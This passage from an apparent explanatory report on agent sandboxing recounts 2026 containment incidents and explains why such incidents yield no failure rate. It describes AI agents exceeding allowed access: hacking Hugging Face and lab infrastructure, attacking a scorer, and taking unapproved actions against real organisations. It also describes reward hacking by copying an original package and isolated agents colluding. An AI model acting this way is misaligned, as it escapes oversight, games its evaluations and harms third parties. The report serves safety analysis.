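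A separate grader adds the time needed to start a clean environment and repeat any setup. As a rough guide, Atinafu and Cohen's locked evaluator added 25–31% to the running time of ordinary agents, though their tasks were small. Loops that write GPU code also have fewer isolation technologies to choose from, since Google Cloud's microVMs do not support GPUs and its gVisor option does not protect against every flaw in NVIDIA's drivers.

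### Containment failures in 2026

The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model. The evaluation group METR investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

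The attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the scorer worked rather than stealing the answer key. As METR understands it, many of the agents already had passing answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI places more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. In both accounts, the agents attacked the host's boundaries to influence a score, so the two aims of a sandbox are harder to separate when agents are this capable.

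Impossible tasks probably made matters worse. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. A self-improving loop can create the same pressure if it keeps assigning tasks with broken tests and doesn't reward reporting that a task can't be solved.

OpenAI's investigation also found an example closer to an ordinary coding loop, in which an agent asked to recreate a software package gained access to the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, attempts at complex cheating became more common, and training reinforced them. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques later.

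The incident also damaged some of the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined were false in places, though the alterations it saw were small. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI also failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six runs. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it available.

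In a third kind of failure, agents misused internet access that AISI had deliberately given them. They took unapproved actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The agents did not escape from the virtual machine. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring to its tests.

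According to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027 (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, but it exempts research activities, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing.

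### Why the incidents do not give a failure rate

Each incident shows that a boundary failed or was missing. Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006, about one in 23,500, doesn't measure how likely a sealed environment is to fail, because the affected environments were open. It also leaves out any run in which a connection was open but the model never used it.

AISI's 10 runs out of 122 do not measure the strength of its virtual machines, because no agent tried to break out. OpenAI's 1,200 agents should not be counted as 1,200 separate failures, because once some had found a way to communicate, others could join them. Reports of this kind also leave out boundaries that held and failures that nobody noticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not detected the intrusions on their own.

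Estimating how often a boundary holds requires a count of real attempts to cross it. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate $p$ comes from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 failed escape attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would produce about 100 escapes. This calculation assumes that later attempts are no better than earlier ones, but a self-improving agent is likely to get better at escaping.
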